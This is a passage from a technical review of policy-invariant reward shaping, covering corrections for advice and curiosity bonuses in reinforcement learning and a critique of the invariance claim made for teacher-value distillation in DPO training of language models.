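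To check this, Behboudian and colleagues built a 2 by 2 grid with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, γ = 0.3, and advice that added a reward of 1 for each move away from the goal. From a cell next to the goal, finishing is worth 1. Stepping away and back forever earns 1 on every second step, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.09), or about 1.10, so the optimal policy for the summed reward never finishes. Averaged over 50 runs, the DPBA agent did not converge to the task's optimal policy. Starting with more exploration, at rates of 0.3 and 0.5 instead of 0.1, made no difference. An agent that chose actions by Q′ + Φ_t converged to the task's optimal policy despite the bad advice.

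Harutyunyan and colleagues had claimed that no advice could change the optimal policy under DPBA. One clear counterexample in a grid of four cells is enough to refute that claim, even if DPBA performs well in other environments.

When the advice pointed towards the goal, the corrected version learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. Behboudian and colleagues traced this to the agent adding back the latest potentials, when earlier ones had shaped its past rewards. Suppose Q′ and Φ both start at zero, and Φ has the learning rate of 0.1 that they used in this test. The first time the agent makes an advised move that doesn't reach the goal, the added reward is still zero, so Q′ stays at zero, but the entry for Φ falls to −0.1. The advised move now has a corrected score of −0.1, while every untried move scores 0. The correction therefore penalises the moves the expert recommends until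 Φ settles.

### Fading the advice out

Behboudian and colleagues then took the advice out of the reward altogether. Their method, policy invariant explicit shaping or PIES, learns one table of Q-values from the task reward and a separate table from the advice. When it acts greedily, the agent takes the action with the highest

$$Q(s,a)+\xi\,Q_\psi(s,a)$$

where Q_ψ is the advice's Q-value. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero. After C episodes the agent is an ordinary Sarsa learner, with the ordinary guarantee of convergence. If ξ stayed at 1, the agent would again be pursuing task and advice together, so the invariance comes entirely from the fading.

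In the 2 by 2 grid, PIES reached the optimal policy under bad advice and learned slightly faster than plain Sarsa under good advice. The gain was small because plain Sarsa needed very few episodes there. With good advice, the benefit was clearer in the 20 by 20 grid and in a version of cart-pole that stops after 200 steps. In both, PIES learned faster than Sarsa and did better than the corrected DPBA.

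Behboudian and colleagues tried several values of C and kept the best, which was 5 for the bad advice in the small grid and 50 for the good advice. The agent with the bad advice therefore ignored it completely after five episodes. This confirms that an agent can recover once the advice is gone, but a designer who doesn't know whether the advice is good can't set C this way.

In *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning*, Satsangi and Behboudian (2023) made the same criticism of PIES and replaced its fixed schedule by letting the agent choose, before each episode, whether to follow the advice or its own Q-values from the task reward. This resembles a bandit problem, in which a player must find which of several slot machines pays best, except that one option, the agent's own Q-values, improves with use. Mediocre advice yields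 more reward than untrained Q-values at first, so a standard bandit algorithm can keep choosing the advice and give the Q-values few chances to overtake it.

Their simplest alternative chooses at random, with equal probability, between following the advice and following the learner, until the advice's average return falls below the learner's. It then drops the advice for good. It never drops the learner, so it can still converge to the optimal policy when the advice is bad, but an unlucky run of returns can make it discard good advice. Two other versions use confidence intervals to decide sooner, but they require stronger assumptions about how returns grow. In tests that included a tabular navigation task and cart-pole, all three methods learned faster with good advice and recovered the optimal policy when the advice was bad.

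In the grid and cart-pole experiments by Harutyunyan, Behboudian and their colleagues, the advice was a hand-written rule that was either helpful in nearly every state or harmful in nearly every state. A trained reference model is more likely to be right in familiar states and wrong in others. A single fading weight for the whole environment can't trust the model more in familiar states than in others, and these experiments don't measure how much that would reduce performance.

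### Policies that have to be random

Choosing by Q′ + Φ works if the agent always takes the best action. Some tasks need a policy that randomises, for instance because two states look the same to the agent but require different actions. *Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning* (Xiao, Ramasubramanian and colleagues, 2019) examines what happens to advice in that case. Potentials defined on states still cancel for such policies.

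Look-ahead advice causes difficulty for policy gradient methods, which adjust the probability of each action according to the return that follows it. The advice lowers that return by Φ(s,a), so training moves probability away from the advised actions. These methods don't choose actions by ranking their values, so the correction has to be made in the updates. In REINFORCE, which waits for the complete return of an episode before updating, adding Φ(s,a) back, along with a matching term for the end of the episode, cancels the advice exactly, and the agent learns as if it had received none.

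Actor-critic methods leave more room. They use a second model, the critic, to estimate the value of the next state instead of waiting for the episode to finish. With the correction, the return estimate for an action becomes

$$r+\gamma\Phi(s',a')+\gamma V'(s')$$

where V′ is the critic's estimate under the shaped reward. Once the critic is accurate, V′(s′) is lower than the true value by the average of Φ(s′,a′), and the advice cancels. Before that, it doesn't cancel and can still guide learning. Look-back advice needs no correction here either, because its leftover term depends on the previous action and averages out of the update.

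Xiao and colleagues proved that if training converges, the gradient of the original task's return at that point is at most a constant times the critic's error. With an accurate critic, no small adjustment would improve the final policy, though it may not be the best policy.

Xiao and colleagues compared look-ahead and look-back advice in a 10 by 10 grid with a row of puddles that the agent had to jump, where each jump had a one in five chance of success. Two cells beside the goal looked identical to the agent but needed different moves, so every optimal policy was random there. The agent learned to reach the goal in about 25 episodes with look-back advice, compared with 125 without advice. A potential that depended only on the state helped slightly. Look-ahead advice helped at first, but the agent ultimately took about as long to learn as it did without advice. Xiao and colleagues suggested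 that a poor estimate of the next action can make a good current action look bad.

In the other task, mountain car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Reaching the top earns a reward of 100, but every push carries a penalty, so training can easily settle on sitting still at the bottom. Out of ten runs per method, the car learned to reach the top in one run without advice, two with a state potential, four with look-ahead advice and all ten with look-back advice.

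Part of that difference comes from the content of the advice. The state potential rewarded being close to the goal, which discourages the car from backing up to gain speed, whereas the advice about actions rewarded pushing in the direction of travel. The comparison between look-ahead and look-back advice is cleaner because both used the same potential. Ten runs is a small sample, but the gap between four successes and ten is large. The final potential, which look-back advice leaves uncancelled, was at most 1 in this task, too small to matter beside a reward of 100.

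A follow-up, *Shaping Advice in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Ramasubramanian and Poovendran, 2022), used only the look-back form for advice that depends on the action, because the agents learn from stored experience that doesn't include the next action, and noisy guesses about it can make the rewards oscillate. The paper also extended the method to groups of agents that cooperate or compete, such as predators chasing a faster prey, with similar convergence results.

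The 2019 paper also extended Wiewiora's equivalence to soft Q-learning, which maximises reward plus an entropy bonus. Here too, adding a state potential has the same effect on the updates as raising the table's initial values. Xiao and colleagues warned that the equivalence may fail when a neural network replaces the table. Updating a network's parameters can change its estimates for many states at once, rather than a single entry as in a table, and the result depends on the parameters' initial values.

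## Experiments in deep reinforcement learning

Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table of values with a neural network. Its agents often fall far short of the optimum in hard tasks, unlike the agents in the small environments, which could reach it. The main tests of policy-invariant shaping in this setting used curiosity bonuses, which reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar states.

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduced an exploration bonus known as RND. A fixed network with random weights turns each game screen into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict those numbers. The bonus is the prediction error, which is large for new kinds of screen and shrinks as the second network trains on them.

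A curiosity bonus such as random network distillation (RND) measures how unfamiliar a state is, so it fades as the agent explores, whereas a frozen reference model's scores stay the same throughout training. Results with RND therefore can't show how well a reference model's scores would work. The methods for correcting the bonus still apply to those scores, because they work with almost any added reward.

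RND can also cause policy drift. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, Burda and colleagues noticed that once their agent had collected all the rewards it could reliably get, it kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull. They suggested that the agent keeps getting a bonus for such dangerous moments because they stay rare in its experience.

### Paying the bonus back

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, proposed paying the bonus as usual and taking it all back on the last step of the episode. Their method, PBIM, replaces the bonus on the last of N steps with

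$$F'_{N-1}=-\sum_{n=0}^{N-2}\frac{F_n}{\gamma^{\,N-1-n}}$$

Dividing by powers of γ offsets the discounting between a bonus and its repayment, so the discounted total is zero on every trajectory. From any step onward, the net total is the repayment of bonuses already collected, which the agent can no longer affect. The proof requires only that a bonus not depend on later actions, and a fixed reference model's score for the current action meets that condition.

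If every bonus is positive, the agent receives a large penalty at the last step and may learn to avoid states that come late in an episode. To prevent this, a normalised version first subtracts the average bonus from each one.

Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, generalised this to repayment at any later time, a method they call generalized reward matching (GRM). In the version they tested, the agent repays each bonus after D steps or at the end of the episode, whichever comes first. With D = 1, the reward on most steps is

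$$F'_t=F_t-\gamma^{-1}F_{t-1}$$

This is look-back advice with the bonus as the potential. GRM adds the correction that look-back advice needs at the end of the episode.

Both methods were tested in DoorKey, an 8 by 8 grid where the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal for a reward of 1. Episodes stop after 640 steps. The nth visit to a state earned a bonus of α/n. With α = 0.025 and a discount factor of γ = 0.995, waiting one step beside the goal reduces the goal's discounted reward by 0.005 but earns a bonus of 0.0125 on the second visit, so the bonus encourages the agent to delay.

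| Method | Average steps per episode after training | Training steps to converge |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 634.8 | did not converge |
| Uncorrected bonus | 62.0 | 6.07 million |
| PBIM | 634.7 | did not converge |
| PBIM, normalised | 51.2 | 1.26 million |
| GRM, D = 10, normalised | 38.0 | 1.19 million |
| GRM, D = 1, normalised | 37.5 | 1.67 million |

The agent needed the bonus to learn, and the normalised corrections removed many of its wasted steps. With α = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, a wasted step loses more reward than it gains, and every method ended at between 35.9 and 37.4 steps. Normalised PBIM converged slightly later than the uncorrected bonus in this setting. Forbes and colleagues suggested that an agent can learn too early that the bonus has no long-run value and stop following it before solving the task.

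### Correcting only what would change the optimum

PBIM and GRM cancel the whole bonus, including any part that favours good actions. If a designer added the task reward a second time, the optimal policy would stay the same, but GRM would still cancel the extra copy. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, a later paper from the same group, starts from a weaker condition:

$$\arg\max_a Q_E^*(s,a)=\arg\max_a\left[Q_E^*(s,a)+Q_I^*(s,a)\right]$$

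Here Q_E is the Q-value for the task reward and Q_I is the Q-value for the added reward, both under a policy that is optimal for the task. The added returns may differ between actions as long as the task's best actions remain tied for best and all others remain worse.

The paper's method, ADOPS, enforces this by adjusting the bonus for each action. It compares the action's total value, Q_E + Q_I, with the total value of the state, V_E + V_I:

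| Task value of the action | Total value with the bonus | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Below V_E | Already lower than the state's | None |
| Below V_E | Equal to or higher than the state's | Lower the bonus until the total is just below the state's |
| At least V_E | Equal to or higher than the state's | None |
| At least V_E | Lower than the state's | Raise the bonus until the totals are equal |

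"Just below" means lower by a small constant ε. The same rule would work on a reference model's log-probabilities. In the earlier choice between A, worth 1.0, and B, worth 0.8, adding the reference's scores with α = 0.1 gave totals of about 0.77 for A and 0.79 for B. If the optimal values are known, ADOPS lowers B's score by slightly more than 0.02, which makes A the best choice again.

A's lead is then only ε, which was 10⁻⁷ in the experiments. That is enough for the proof, but an agent with noisy estimates couldn't detect such a small difference.

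The optimal values are unknown during training, so the practical version uses values under the agent's current policy, which requires separate critics for the task reward and the bonus. With these values, if the current policy takes a bad action, the correction may only raise a better action to a tie with it. The proof therefore assumes that training ends in a "stable" policy, meaning that no state has another action that is at least as good under the current policy and strictly better once the agent has switched to it. This assumption is mild for an agent that keeps exploring, but the main proof also uses exact values, which a neural network only approximates.

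The critics are especially inaccurate early in training, because an agent that has not yet found any task reward has almost no basis for ranking actions by task value. A variant called ADOPES therefore starts with the uncorrected bonus and gradually introduces the correction, which reaches full strength at the end of training.

### The test in Montezuma's Revenge

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* compares these methods in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards can be hundreds of steps apart even for a perfect player. All agents learned with PPO, a standard policy gradient method, and received some form of the RND bonus. The p-values come from two-sided t-tests.

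| Method | Runs | Task return compared with the uncorrected bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected RND bonus | 20 | |
| PBIM, with and without normalisation | 1 each | No task reward at all |
| GRM, D = 1, normalised | 10 | Lower, p = 0.009 |
| GRM, D = 1 | 10 | Lower, p = 0.031 |
| PIES | 20 | Lower, p = 0.059 |
| ADOPS | 20 | Higher, no p-value given |
| ADOPES | 20 | Higher, p = 0.038 |
| ADOPES with half the bonus | 20 | Higher, no p-value given |

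PBIM failed because it scales up earlier bonuses by powers of 1/γ before subtracting them. A bonus from the first step is multiplied by 1/γ^(N−1). DoorKey episodes last at most 640 steps, so with γ = 0.995 this factor reaches about 25. Episodes in Montezuma's Revenge can last 4,500 steps, and with γ = 0.99 the factor can exceed 10¹⁹. Rewards of that size appeared in training and pushed the probability of standing still to 1 almost immediately.

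For an agent that could calculate its return exactly, discounting would shrink such a final correction back to an ordinary size, but a neural network has to learn from the huge undiscounted number. Ordinary potential-based shaping avoids this problem because its final correction is the potential of a single state, which need not grow with the length of the episode.

With D = 1, GRM has no such explosion, because each bonus grows by only about 1 per cent before it is subtracted. But an agent that moves through equally unfamiliar states then receives about −0.01 times the bonus at each step, instead of the bonus itself. It gains only by moving to a less familiar state. This probably explains part of GRM's poor result, though D = 1 was chosen based on single runs at each delay.

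PIES, which fades the added reward to zero, did well at first, but its performance fell as the bonus approached zero halfway through training and never recovered. The tested version differed slightly from the method that Behboudian and colleagues had proposed. It faded a bonus within the agent's reward, whereas their agent learned the task values separately from the start. The early success may simply have come from the bonus passing through better weights as it shrank, since ADOPES learned faster with half the bonus, which suggests that the standard weight was too high.

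All three versions of ADOPS beat PIES with p-values below 0.0001. The evidence that they beat the uncorrected bonus is weaker. The paper reports a significant difference only for ADOPES (p = 0.038), which is modest support because it is one of several comparisons.

### Why the guaranteed methods learned worse

PBIM, GRM and PIES all have guarantees about the optimal policy, yet they did worse than a bonus without one, partly because the agents were far from optimal. In Burda and colleagues' original experiments, RND averaged 8,152 points in this game, against 2,497 for PPO without a bonus and 4,753 for an average human. Their agents only occasionally finished the first level, which has six doors and four keys that each work once. To open the last two doors, the agent has to save keys that it could use earlier for immediate points.

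A proof of policy invariance applies to the policy that a perfect learner would end with. An agent that rarely gets past the first level still has most of the game's rewards to find, and the uncorrected bonus helps by rewarding exploration. The agent loses little reward by jumping over skulls while it knows of nothing better to do. But rewarding exploration also changes the optimal policy, so a correction that prevents this change removes some of the help. In DoorKey, where agents got close to the shortest route, the same kind of change in the optimal policy was the main remaining problem, and the corrected bonuses performed better.

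This doesn't justify adding a reference model's scores to the reward without correction. Log-probabilities are higher for actions the reference model is already likely to take, so adding them may discourage the exploration that made RND useful.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) stresses that invariance proofs show that a term is safe, but not that it helps. It cites an experiment by Müller and Kudenko in which adding a constant to the potential improved deep reinforcement learning. In the idealised theory, the constant shifts every policy's return equally and should make no difference. It probably helped because it changed how far the network's initial estimates were from the values it had to learn.

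Bahrpeyma also describes how an implementation can lose the guarantee. Many agents learn from stored experience, and the potential may change after a step is stored, for instance because it comes from a model that is still learning. Suppose the potentials of both states in a stored step have since risen by 5. If the program updates only the next state's potential, the shaping reward rises by 5γ, and nothing cancels the increase. Updating both potentials restores the correct form, but the agent then has to learn from a reward that keeps changing.

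### A log-ratio from the agent's best episodes

Pham, Vaze and Chin (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Regularization*, tested a term much closer to a reference model's log-probability. Their reference is a tally of the actions in the ten best episodes the agent has stored. If an action has frequency p in those episodes and q in the agent's recent play, its log-ratio is log(p/q). They use a bounded version:

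$$2\tanh\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\log\tfrac{p}{q}\right)=\frac{2(p-q)}{p+q}$$

An action that makes up 30 per cent of the best episodes and 10 per cent of recent play scores 1. If it makes up only 0.1 per cent of the best episodes, it scores −1.96, compared with −4.6 for the raw log-ratio. The bonus is this score multiplied by a weight β, usually 0.5, and by m, the average size of recent task rewards. The bonus decreases linearly to zero over training. In the main experiments, actions are counted without regard to the state, so an action gets the same score everywhere in a game.

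The bonus isn't potential-based, but Pham and colleagues proved that if it never faded, it would reduce task return by at most 4βm/(1 − γ). This is the earlier general bound with a score range of 4. At β = 0.5, it is twice the return of an agent that earns m at every step, so the bound rules out very little. Fading removes the bonus from later rewards, but they point out that it does not undo the updates the bonus has already caused.

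The method was run once on each of 49 Atari games and had a median score of 148.4 per cent, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human scores 100. The median for published PPO results was 82.0 per cent. Much of that gap probably comes from the network, because switching to a deeper one without any bonus raised the median on a set of ten games from 56.4 to 152.6 per cent.

With the same network and matched random seeds, PPO averaged 146.6 per cent with the bonus and 142.7 per cent without it. The differences in the three matched comparisons were +4.0, −43.2 and +51.1 percentage points, so the average gain is much smaller than the variation between runs.

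The bonus's weight, β, had a clearer effect. In single runs, weights up to 0.5 gave medians between 153.8 and 156.6 per cent. The median fell to 143.9 per cent at β = 1 and 99.5 per cent at β = 2, even though the bonus faded to zero in both cases. A temporary bonus can therefore still leave an agent performing worse at the end of training.

At β = 0.5, keeping the bonus constant instead of fading it lowered the median only slightly, from 156.6 to 154.9. Fading mattered much more in a small simulated task where Pham and colleagues reversed the reference's preferences and set β to 2. On one measure, learning reached 0.995 without the bonus, −0.805 with a constant bonus, and 0.990 with a bonus that faded over 40 updates.

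Another experiment used a gate that applies the bonus only when its scores correlate positively with the estimated task advantages. Like ADOPS, the gate uses the task's own values to determine when to rely on the added reward, but it has no comparable guarantee about the final policy. The gated version averaged 160.1 per cent on the ten games, beating plain PPO in two of three matched comparisons and losing the third by 1.2 points.

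Finally, Pham and colleagues replaced the tally with a trained imitation model, which makes the method even closer to using an ordinary reference model. The average median fell to 63.1 per cent, less than half the score with the tally. They did not isolate the cause. The imitation model scored slightly higher, at 68.4 per cent, when the bonus was not faded out, so the low score doesn't seem to come from a bonus that lasted too long.

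## Preference training of language models with a teacher's signals

Developers often train a small language model on pairs of answers that people have compared, with a larger model as its teacher. Kwon and colleagues warn against adding the teacher's log-probabilities or Q-values to the reward. Their alternative, teacher value-based knowledge distillation (TVKD), adds V_φ(s′) − V_φ(s), the change in the teacher's value from one token to the next, where φ marks the teacher. They claim that this preserves policy invariance. They are right that log-probabilities and Q-values can change the optimal policy, but their proof doesn't show that the change in value is safer, because it also leaves a term in the total reward when the text ends, namely the teacher's value at the final state.

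### Direct preference optimization

Each training example consists of a prompt x, an answer y_w that someone preferred and an answer y_l that they rejected. The standard assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of this choice depends on the difference between the two rewards:

$$P(y_w\succ y_l)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If answer A is worth 1.0 and answer B is worth 0.8, people choose A about 55 per cent of the time.

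One way to use such data is to train a reward model on the comparisons and then run reinforcement learning with a KL penalty to π_ref, the model from which training starts. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, needs neither the reward model nor the reinforcement learning. It takes the formula for the KL-regularised optimum, in which π* is proportional to π_ref exp(r/β), and solves it for the reward:

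$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one answer's reward from the other's. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry model gives a loss that involves only π_ref and the policy in training, π_θ:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

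Suppose A and B are the only possible answers, A's true reward is 0.2 higher than B's, π_ref produces each answer half the time, and β is 0.1. The average loss over many comparisons is lowest when β times the difference between A's and B's log-ratios equals 0.2. The log-odds of A are then 0.2/0.1 = 2, so the trained model produces A 88 per cent of the time.

### Reading logits as Q-values

DPO treats a whole answer as one action. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derived the same loss from the token-level decision process, and TVKD builds on their derivation. A language model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It gets the probabilities by exponentiating the logits and dividing by the total. A soft-optimal policy gets its probabilities from its Q-values in the same way, so any language model is soft-optimal for some reward, with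 its logits as the Q-values. The value of a state is then

$$V(s)=\beta\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}$$

Rafailov and colleagues added up the token rewards over an answer and found

$$\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)=V(s_0)+\sum_t\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t|s_t)}$$

on the assumption that the value is zero once the text has ended. Both answers start from the same prompt, so V(s_0) cancels just as Z(x) did, and the DPO loss follows.

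On this reading, a token's log-ratio shows how much the token contributed to the preference. Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on summaries of Reddit posts and gave it a correct summary of a post about a job offer. They then changed the salary in the summary to $250,000 and the job from entry-level to management. The token scores changed at the altered words and barely changed elsewhere.

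That is a single illustration, but they also ran a quantitative test. The model searched for its most probable answer by keeping several partial answers at each step. Keeping five raised its win rate against the summaries people had preferred by 10 to 15 per cent. Keeping more than five made the answers far longer and lowered the win rate. So the trained model's log-probabilities carry information about preferences, but an agent that maximises them too thoroughly produces worse answers.

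Adding the same number to every logit in a state changes the state's value but not the probabilities, which matters for TVKD. For example, logits of 2 and 0 give probabilities of 88 and 12 per cent, and so do logits of 12 and 10, but with β = 1 the state's value is 2.13 in the first case and 12.13 in the second. Rafailov and colleagues proved that such shifts affect neither the policy nor the preferences, again provided that the value is zero at the end. The DPO loss depends only on probabilities, so it does not determine the overall level of the logits in any state.

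### Every token score telescopes

Kwon and colleagues compute the value V_φ from the logits of a DPO-trained teacher and use it as a potential, without discounting. To prove that this differs from using log-probabilities, they sum the shaping terms over an answer. The changes in value telescope, so the sum depends only on the values at the start and end. They argue that log-probabilities and Q-values depend on the action, so their terms don't cancel and the sum depends on the whole sequence of actions. In their conference slides, they state more generally that "action-dependent reward shaping breaks policy invariance".

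This is false in general, as the corridor example showed. TVKD's own term is another counterexample, because it also depends on the chosen token.

In text generation, moreover, any token score is a potential difference. A state contains all the text so far, so it has only one possible history, and we can define its potential as the sum of the scores along that history:

$$\Phi(s_t)=\sum_{i<t}\psi(s_i,a_i)\qquad\Rightarrow\qquad \psi(s_t,a_t)=\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$$

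This is possible in text because each state after the prompt has exactly one token leading into it, which leaves one free potential for each score. It isn't possible in a gridworld, where many routes lead to the same cell and would require different potentials for it.

Suppose a teacher gives the tokens of two short answers these log-probabilities:

| | Token scores | Potential after each token |
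|---|---|---|
| Answer A | −0.5, −0.3, −0.1 | −0.5, −0.8, −0.9 |
| Answer B | −1.5, −0.2 | −1.5, −1.7 |

Each score is the difference between neighbouring potentials, and the potential at the prompt is zero. The terminal condition fails because the final potentials are −0.9 for A and −1.7 for B, when both should be zero. Adding these scores with α = 1 therefore raises A by 0.8 relative to B. To meet the condition, a designer would have to change the last score to +0.8 for A and +1.5 for B, which would make both totals zero.

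Jenner and colleagues give an abstract example of the same problem. Their agent starts at zero on the number line and can only move outwards, in either direction. At most one path connects any two states, so every reward passes a test that compares different paths between the same two points. They call a reward that passes this test finitely conservative. Yet one direction can earn more than the other, and the reward then changes which direction is best. Two different answers to a prompt are like the two directions, since they never arrive at the same text.

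### What remains when the text ends

On token sequences without discounting, then, only the total score of the finished answer matters. How a designer spreads that total over the tokens can affect how fast a model learns, but not which policy is optimal. If Ψ(y) is the total for answer y, the optimum with a KL penalty is

$$\pi^*(y|x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)+\alpha\Psi(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

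and an added term is harmless for every task reward only if Ψ is the same for all answers to a prompt. The totals for the scores under discussion are as follows.

| Score added at each token | Total for a finished answer, apart from a constant for the prompt |
|---|---|
| Teacher's log-probability | The teacher's log-probability for the whole answer |
| Teacher's Q-value | β times that log-probability, plus the sum of V_φ over the states along the way |
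| Change in the teacher's value | V_φ(s_T), the value computed after the last token |
| Change in the teacher's value, with V_φ(s_T) set to zero | Zero |

Adding the teacher's log-probabilities to the reward makes the optimal policy proportional to π_ref π_φ^(α/β) exp(r/β), so the teacher acts as a second starting model. In the example with answers A and B, suppose the teacher writes A one time in ten. At α = 0.1, adding its log-probabilities reduces the student's share of A from 88 to 45 per cent. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) gives the exact optimum for a related design, in which the KL penalty is a weighted average over several models, with weights that add up to 1. In the design described here, the exponents on the two models add up to 1 + α/β because the teacher's log-probability is added without its own entropy bonus. This larger total makes the policy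 more concentrated.

TVKD's term changes the optimal policy in the same way. Suppose V_φ(s_T) is 2.0 after A and 2.5 after B, and α is 0.7. The totals are then 1.0 + 1.4 = 2.4 for A and 0.8 + 1.75 = 2.55 for B. The student's share of A falls from 88 to 18 per cent, even though the added term is a difference between state values.

One step in the appendix of Kwon and colleagues hides this. They write the shaped Q-value as

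$$\tilde Q(s,a)=Q(s,a)+\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')]-\Phi(s)$$

and conclude that the ranking of the actions stays the same, because the difference depends only on Φ(s) and the expected Φ(s′). But the next state depends on the action, so Φ(s′) can differ between actions and reorder them. The formula also leaves out all the shaping terms after the current step. With those included, the potentials in the middle cancel, and the undiscounted result is Q(s,a) + E[Φ(s_T)] − Φ(s). The ranking is safe if Φ(s_T) is always zero. The appendix formula is correct for the last token of an answer, and there, unless the final potential is zero, it gives exactly the case in which the ranking can change.

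The true value after the last token is zero, but a neural network doesn't enforce this. It produces logits for a finished text as it does for any other, and the value computed from them can be anything. Adding a constant to all the logits changes this value without changing the teacher's probabilities. In the middle of an answer, the next difference subtracts this shift, but at the end nothing does. Two teachers with identical probabilities could therefore give TVKD different optimal policies.

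The derivations in the appendices do not settle the matter. One sets the optimal value of the shaped problem, not the teacher's value, to zero at the end. Another adds the teacher's value of the second-to-last state to the equation for the final token without the weight α, where a zero final potential would require −αV_φ. Both derivations end with a loss that uses the full change in value at every token, including the last.

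### An invariant term would leave the loss unchanged

Setting V_φ(s_T) to zero would repair the proof, but it would also make the method no different from DPO. Each answer's shaping terms would then sum to −V_φ(s_0), which is the same for both answers because they share a prompt. These sums would cancel, so the TVKD loss would equal the DPO loss for every α.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) analyses what different kinds of data reveal about a reward. Even unlimited Bradley–Terry comparisons of complete trajectories can't determine potential shaping whose potential is zero at terminal states and equal at all starting states. They also can't determine the reward of transitions that the agent can never reach. DPO compares answers to the same prompt, so the starting potentials don't need to be equal.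 Any shaping term whose potential is zero at terminal states leaves the preference probabilities unchanged, so DPO can't learn anything from it.

In reinforcement learning, a learner can respond to each reward as it arrives, so a potential-based term can help even when it leaves the optimal policy unchanged, by spreading information about the outcome over the individual tokens. DPO lacks this benefit because its loss contains only sums over tokens. *Length Value Model* (2026), which uses a model of text length as a potential, correctly states the conditions for leaving the optimal policy unchanged, including that the terminal potential must be zero.

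So if TVKD has an effect, it comes from the part that isn't invariant. Kwon and colleagues' results point the same way. α could not have mattered if the final value were zero, but when they varied it between 0.1 and 1.5, the student did best at 0.7 and worse at lower and higher values.

### TVKD as a preference margin

After cancellation, TVKD's loss is the DPO loss with one number subtracted inside σ:

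$$\alpha\left[V_\varphi(s_T^w)-V_\varphi(s_T^l)\right]$$

*Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) had already proposed a loss of this form for a different reason. Ordinary DPO uses only which answer was preferred, so it ignores whether the other answer was slightly worse or toxic. The paper's loss subtracts an offset that grows with the difference in quality, so the model has to separate the two answers by more when one is clearly better. With an offset of zero, the loss reduces to ordinary DPO. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) groups this method with SimPO, a DPO variant that requires the preferred answer to lead by a target margin.

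A good offset can improve the trade-off between reward and closeness to the starting model. Amini and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large, an older language model, to write positive film reviews, taking the offset from a sentiment classifier. They then identified the models that no other model beat on both measures. With three sizes of training set, the offset method produced 100, 66 and 100 per cent of these models. In a similar test on avoiding toxic text, the shares were 100, 100 and 57 per cent. TVKD could therefore improve a student without preserving the optimum of DPO, provided the teacher's final values are a useful guide to quality.

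It is doubtful that the teacher's final values are higher for the answers people prefer. Kwon and colleagues found that the total of the shaping terms was higher for the preferred answer than for the rejected one in 25.82 per cent of pairs, whereas chance would give 50 per cent. V_φ(s_0) is the same for both answers, so this comparison depends only on the final values. They present the result as a success because the figure for summed log-probabilities was only 19.56 per cent, or 19.72 per cent after a correction for length. Unless many pairs tied, however, the teacher's final value was higher for the rejected answer most of the time, and adding it to the reward pulls the optimal policy towards answers that people liked less.

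Such a signal might help by changing how much the student learns from each pair. DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight that starts at one half for every pair and shrinks as the student fits the label. TVKD changes only this weight. At α = 0.7, the initial weight falls to 0.41 if the preferred answer's final value is 0.5 lower than the rejected answer's, and rises to 0.59 if it is 0.5 higher. Training would then concentrate on pairs where the teacher's values match the human labels, which might filter out some doubtful labels. Kwon and colleagues do not test this explanation.

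### The comparison of added rewards

Their most direct evidence for the claim comes from changing only the added reward. The teacher was LLaMA-3.1-8B, with about 8 billion parameters, and the student was LLaMA-3.2-1B, with about 1 billion. Both models first learned from 10,000 examples of good answers, and the student then trained on DPO-MIX-7K, a set of preference pairs.

Kwon and colleagues tried two scores that depend on the action and four potentials that depend on the state. Margin accuracy is the percentage of test pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher reward. For MT-Bench, GPT-4o mini graded answers to a set of questions out of 10. AlpacaEval is the percentage of comparisons won against TVKD, again judged by GPT-4o mini, so TVKD's own score is 50 by definition.

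| Added reward | Margin accuracy | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of the chosen token | 18.29 | 3.61 | 37.18 |
| Log-probability of the chosen token | 18.31 | 3.43 | 32.50 |
| Potential: highest token probability | 28.86 | 3.79 | 36.07 |
| Potential: highest minus second-highest probability | 30.23 | 3.90 | 48.81 |
| Potential: average logit under the teacher | 30.23 | 3.45 | 49.42 |
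| Potential: V_φ, as in TVKD | 30.23 | 3.97 | 50.00 |

The potentials did better on average, but the groups overlap on both benchmarks. The average logit, one of the four potentials, scored 3.45 on MT-Bench, below the 3.61 for the chosen token's logit. The highest token probability, another potential, won fewer AlpacaEval comparisons than the chosen token's logit. Plain DPO, with no added reward, scored 3.70 on MT-Bench in the same setting, so the student did worse there with the average logit than with no shaping.

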